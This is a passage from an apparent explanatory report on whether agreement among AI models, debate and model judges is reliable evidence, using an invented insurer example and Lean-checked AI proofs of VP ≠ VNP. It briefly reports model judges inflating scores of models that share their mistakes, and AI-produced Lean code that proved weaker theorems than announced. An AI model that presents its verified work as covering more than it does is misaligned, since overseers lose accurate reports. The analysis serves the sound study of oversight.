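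In a further test, Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the other agents' arguments with arguments about unrelated problems. The vote was more accurate with these unrelated arguments than after real debate in five of the six comparisons. This suggests that much of the improvement over a single answer comes from a second attempt at the question, not from anything the other agents contribute. However, the software cut each agent's argument to about 140 tokens before the others read it, which may have removed the steps an agent would need to recognise a better argument. This could help explain why the result differs from that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that arguments mattered.

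### Facts that disappear during discussion

Agents can also reach agreement by dropping the facts that divided them. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents discussed contested moral dilemmas and public issues from the news. The researchers divided the background to each issue into short facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position of yes or no. After each of three rounds, another language model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

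Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained almost all the critical facts. The table shows the share that remained after three rounds in which every agent could read all the others' messages.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

The loss was sometimes greater when the agents passed messages along a chain. On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents in a chain kept only 27.3% of the critical facts.

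These figures may exaggerate the loss, because an agent could take a fact into account without repeating it in its last message. Deciding which facts are critical also involves judgment, and human annotators matched the labels only about 77% of the time. The figures do show that a final consensus can mention far fewer facts than the agents had at the start, but they don't measure accuracy, because the issues had no agreed answers.

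If one agent knows that a patient is allergic to a drug, but after three rounds of debate all the agents recommend the drug without mentioning the allergy, their agreement does not show that any of them considered the allergy. Wang and Yang's medical debates had a similar result. After debate, the agents' arguments contradicted each other less but also had less in common.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

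A judge without an answer key may work out its own answer and approve any answer that matches. Its approval is then no stronger evidence than a second vote. For the two correlated models in the earlier example, that means a likelihood ratio of about 2.9.

A judge of this kind also gives misleading scores when used to compare models. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of four-option questions and counts an answer as correct if it matches its own. The last column uses the earlier example's error correlation of 0.39, with the same wrong answer in 60% of joint errors.

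| True accuracy of the model being judged | Score if its errors are independent of the judge's | Score if it shares the judge's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| 50% | 43.3% | 58.5% |

Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get scores 11 points apart, only because one of them resembles the judge. Goel and colleagues found this kind of bias in real judges, which gave higher scores to models more like themselves, as measured by CAPA. They controlled for accuracy, because an accurate model deserves a high score and also tends to agree with an accurate judge. The result extends an earlier finding that judges favour their own output.

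Kim and colleagues found that judges inflate the scores of weaker models that share their mistakes. The example shows why weaker models benefit most. A model's score is too high when the wrong answers it shares with the judge outnumber the right answers the judge rejects. The model with 50% accuracy shares a wrong answer with the judge on 10.7% of questions and has a right answer rejected on only 2.2%. For the model with 80% accuracy, the figures are 6.1% and 9.8%, so its score is too low even though it also shares mistakes with the judge.

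This makes the models look closer than they are. Their true accuracies differ by 30 points, but their scores differ by only 18 when both models share the judge's mistakes. When only the weaker model shares them, the scores are 58.5% and 65.3%, a gap of 6.8 points.

### Judges that accept invalid reasoning

A judge can also approve an invalid argument that reaches the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues found that models overlooked many more errors in a solution when told that its wrong answer was correct. A judge that has worked out the same answer as the solution might overlook errors in the same way.

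Process reward models are trained to score each step of an argument, not just the answer. In June 2026 tests on invalid reasoning that ends in a valid answer, such models scored between 41.6% and 67.8%, so a step-by-step judge can still miss the flaw when the conclusion is correct.

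## How to measure what an agreement is worth

Published error correlations vary too much between models and tasks to show how far to trust agreement in a particular job. Someone who relies on cross-checking has to measure its value on their own questions. They need correct answers to some of those questions, but not access to the models' weights.

### Collecting and labelling answers

Suppose an insurer has two models decide which of four policy clauses covers a claim. It picks 500 recent claims at random and gives each one to both models. Neither model sees the other's answer, because agreement after an exchange may only mean that one model followed the other. If the insurer wants the models to debate afterwards, it keeps a record of their first answers.

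An experienced claims handler then decides all 500 claims without seeing the models' answers. A third model would be cheaper, but it would mark any mistake it shares with the other two as correct. If the two models agree on 400 claims and are wrong on 32 of them, their shared answers are 92% accurate. If the third model made 16 of the same 32 mistakes, the measured accuracy would be 96%.

The sample needs to include claims the models disagree on, because both models may be wrong about those too. The following results are invented.

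| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Same clause, right | 368 |
| Same clause, wrong | 32 |
| Different clauses, one of them right | 80 |
| Different clauses, both wrong | 20 |

Both models are wrong on 52 claims and choose the same wrong clause on 32 of those, so the wrong-answer coincidence rate is 62%. Random choices among the three wrong clauses would give 33%. The models are right on 81.6% of claims on average, and two models with that accuracy and independent errors would both be wrong on about 17 claims rather than 52.

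### Changing the form of the question

Models can agree partly because of how the question is laid out, since they can favour certain positions in a list of options. If two models always picked the first of four clauses when unsure, they would agree on every claim both were unsure about if they saw the clauses in the same order, but on only a quarter of those claims if each got its own random order. Randomising the order separately for each model takes no extra runs, so there is little reason not to do it.

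Rewording takes extra runs. The insurer could reorder the facts of a claim, or cut a passage that has no bearing on the decision, and ask both models again. If either model changes its answer, the insurer can treat the claim as disputed. The models may still agree after rewording and be wrong, so the insurer should measure accuracy again on the claims where they still agree.

### Splitting shared answers by their reasons

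The insurer can also check whether the models' reasons help predict which shared answers are wrong. It first writes down a test for whether two arguments are aligned, such as whether they rely on the same facts and policy terms. Someone who doesn't know which answers are right then applies the test to the arguments for the 400 shared answers.

| Reasoning | Shared answers | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
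|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 300 | 285 | 95% | 92% to 97% |
| Differing | 100 | 83 | 83% | 74% to 89% |
| All | 400 | 368 | 92% | 89% to 94% |

The models' reasons differ for 83 of the 368 shared answers that are right (23%) and 17 of the 32 that are wrong (53%), a likelihood ratio of 0.42. The odds that a shared answer is right are 11.5 to 1 overall, 4.9 to 1 when the reasons differ, and 19 to 1 when they align.

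Whether agreement is useful as a check depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a mistake costs an insurer ten times as much as having a person review a claim, and the reviewer catches every mistake. Review then saves money when more than 10% of the answers are wrong.

| Policy | Reviews | Mistakes left | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 32 | 320 |
| Review 100 shared answers at random | 100 | 24 | 340 |
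| Review the 100 with differing reasons | 100 | 15 | 250 |
| Review everything | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Without splitting the shared answers by whether the reasons match, the insurer would review none of them, because only 8% are wrong. But the interval for that error rate runs from 6% to 11%, so it couldn't be sure of that choice. With the split, the decision is clear for both groups. The error rate is between 3% and 8% when the reasons match and between 11% and 26% when they differ, so the insurer should review only the second group. It would still miss 15 mistakes, almost half of the total, in the group whose reasons match.

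With a different cost per mistake, the split may not affect what the insurer should review. Reviewing nothing would be cheapest if a mistake cost less than about six reviews, and reviewing everything would be cheapest if it cost more than 20.

### When the sign reverses

The same rule could do harm on another task. Suppose the two models also calculate how much to pay on each claim. Unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same amount, so most shared mistakes come from both models misreading the policy in the same way, with matching reasoning. If the models agree on 400 amounts, they might be right on 272 of the 300 where their reasoning matches (91%) and 96 of the 100 where it differs. Accuracy across all 400 is still 92%.

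If the insurer kept reviewing the answers with differing reasons, it would find 4 mistakes and miss 28. Together, the reviews and the missed mistakes would be equivalent to 380 reviews, compared with 320 if it reviewed nothing. Nobody could have told from the overall accuracy that the rule had stopped working.

Small samples can also mislead. If only 10 of the labelled answers had differing reasons and 8 of them were right, the interval would run from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to base a decision on. When few answers have differing reasons, the insurer can label all of them and only some of the others, then weight the two groups by their true sizes to get the overall accuracy. If it tries several definitions of alignment, it should choose one using half of the labels and test it on the other half. Otherwise it may pick a definition that did well by chance.

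The insurer should repeat the measurement when it changes a model, a prompt or the kind of claim. Between full measurements, a smaller check can detect a decline. If accuracy is still 92%, about 8 of 100 newly labelled shared answers should be wrong, and only about one batch in 80 would contain 15 or more mistakes. A result like that is a good reason to repeat the full measurement.

### Ways to make agreement worth more

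Using models from different developers is the easiest way to seek independence, but it brought only modest gains in Kohli's panel and on the HuggingFace leaderboard. It helped more with computer programs, though voting among programs from different models still gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

Checking answers with different evidence or tools can help more than asking another model, because it may remove the cause of a shared mistake. Suppose the insurer asks a third model about the shared answers, and it agrees with 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the accuracy of the answers it agrees with from 92% to 94.5%. If a search of past court rulings instead confirms 90% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 9 and the confirmed answers are 99% accurate.

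Those figures are invented, but some evidence supports the principle. Replacing one of seven judges with a separate verification signal made close votes more accurate. But in the radiology experiment, giving every model the same report did not make the majority more reliable.

Wang and Yang required models to state the grounds for their answers. This doesn't give the models new information, and it didn't make their answers more accurate. But it makes contradictions easier to find, so it could help sort agreements by reasoning more accurately.

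Another option is to keep the same models and learn how to interpret their answers. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, did this with three older open models of 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2) on questions about mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Kallem recorded each answer's similarity to the other models' answers, the model's stated confidence, its accuracy on the same kind of question, and a rating of the answer's reasoning from another run of Mistral. Kallem then trained a small neural network on labelled examples to predict which answer was right.

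On average, the trained network was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the best single model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote. The vote was therefore 3.5 points less accurate than the best model alone. Similarity between the answers was the most useful information, and the ratings of the reasoning also helped.

Some of the gain may have come from knowing which model was best at each subject, which doesn't require comparing answers. Kallem describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, one of the four question sets, but TruthfulQA has only 817.

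Learned consensus can't correct an answer that all three models share, because it can only choose among the answers they gave. It could still help with shared answers by estimating how likely each one is to be right, and Kallem reports that the system's probability estimates were more accurate too. But training and tuning it took 800 labelled questions per subject, more than the insurer needs to measure its agreement directly.

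### Checking the argument itself

When a program can test an answer, running it is usually better than asking another model. For example, multiplying 7 by 143 shows that 1,001 is not prime. Running code shows only whether it works on the cases tested. Most of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on some inputs after passing their entry tests. A model that misunderstood the task when it wrote the code may also repeat the misunderstanding in the tests it writes.

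A proof checker can test every step of a mathematical argument. The most widely used is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models write theorems and proofs as code. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how convincing the argument sounds or whether its conclusion is already known to be true.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave an unusual demonstration of how this differs from agreement. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that they released AI-written proofs of the same theorem a few hours apart, both with Lean versions. The theorem, VP ≠ VNP, is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of more than two quintillion products. There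 is a shortcut for the determinant, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. The AI models proved his conjecture, showing that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

Agreement on the answer alone would have been worth almost nothing here, because two models trained on text about Valiant's conjecture could both have given the right answer by repeating it, without a proof.

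### Whether the two proofs take different routes

Accounts conflict on how much the proofs differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote after a first look that the techniques seem similar. Both proofs compress the computation in some way and finish with diagonalization, an old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), describes two different routes, but mostly compares the proofs' length and results. A Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, describes some shared ideas but also differences at key steps.

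In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof divides the problem into two cases. The proof settles one with an argument about rank (roughly, how many independent rows a table has) and the other with diagonalization.

The results differ as well. For a table with n rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

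for some positive constant c, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every power of n, and Anthropic's is the stronger. The two arguments can't be the same at every step, or they would give the same bound. The most likely reading is that they share a strategy and carry it out differently. The projects weren't completely isolated from each other either, since 新智元 notes that Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript.

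If neither proof had a Lean version, this overlap would matter a great deal, because a false step in the shared strategy could invalidate both. But Lean checks each proof separately, so the theorem would be just as secure if the two were identical.

The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows the kind of mistake a proof checker prevents. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, fewer than half of them with Lean code. A single sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, all without Lean code.

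### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written in code, but it can't check that the code states the theorem someone meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never said that it did.

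A similar gap appeared when both companies disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. For VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI's Lean proof covers circuits (sequences of additions and multiplications) that compute the permanent exactly, which is enough to prove the theorem. Its paper also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent.

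Definitions need the same care. A circuit can reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the Lean definition left that out by mistake, the theorem would apply only to a weaker kind of calculation, and Lean would still accept the proof. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), which also has an AI-written Lean proof, notes that there seems to be no established Lean library for such circuits. Its definitions are therefore new, and the paper warns that they could contain errors.

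When a trusted statement of a theorem already exists, software can check whether the proved theorem matches it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a program that confirmed that the theorem Anthropic's AI agents had proved matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. VP ≠ VNP had no such statement, so Anthropic had AI models judge whether the Lean statement matched the paper, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. This is also cross-checking, and these models could share a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the proof. But they needed to compare only the theorem and its definitions with the paper, not all 73,000 lines of code.

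A second proof is also useful here. If the two companies wrote their definitions separately, a mathematician could try to prove in Lean that the definitions are equivalent. Failure would point to a mistake in at least one of them. Success would rule out any mistake that only one company made, but not a misreading that both shared.

The kernel can have faults too, and Xena mentions one that Lean's developers had to fix. Sutherland (2026) therefore also used other kernels to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nanoda and con-leche, two kernels that other programmers had written independently, accepted the full proof. This is N-version programming applied to proof checkers. Separately written kernels might share a fault, as the students' programs did, but a false theorem would get through only if its proof also relied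 on that fault.

Most questions people ask AI models aren't pure mathematics, and a proof checker such as Lean takes facts about the world as given. It could confirm that an insurance payout follows from the policy's formula and the details of a claim, but not that hail damaged the roof.
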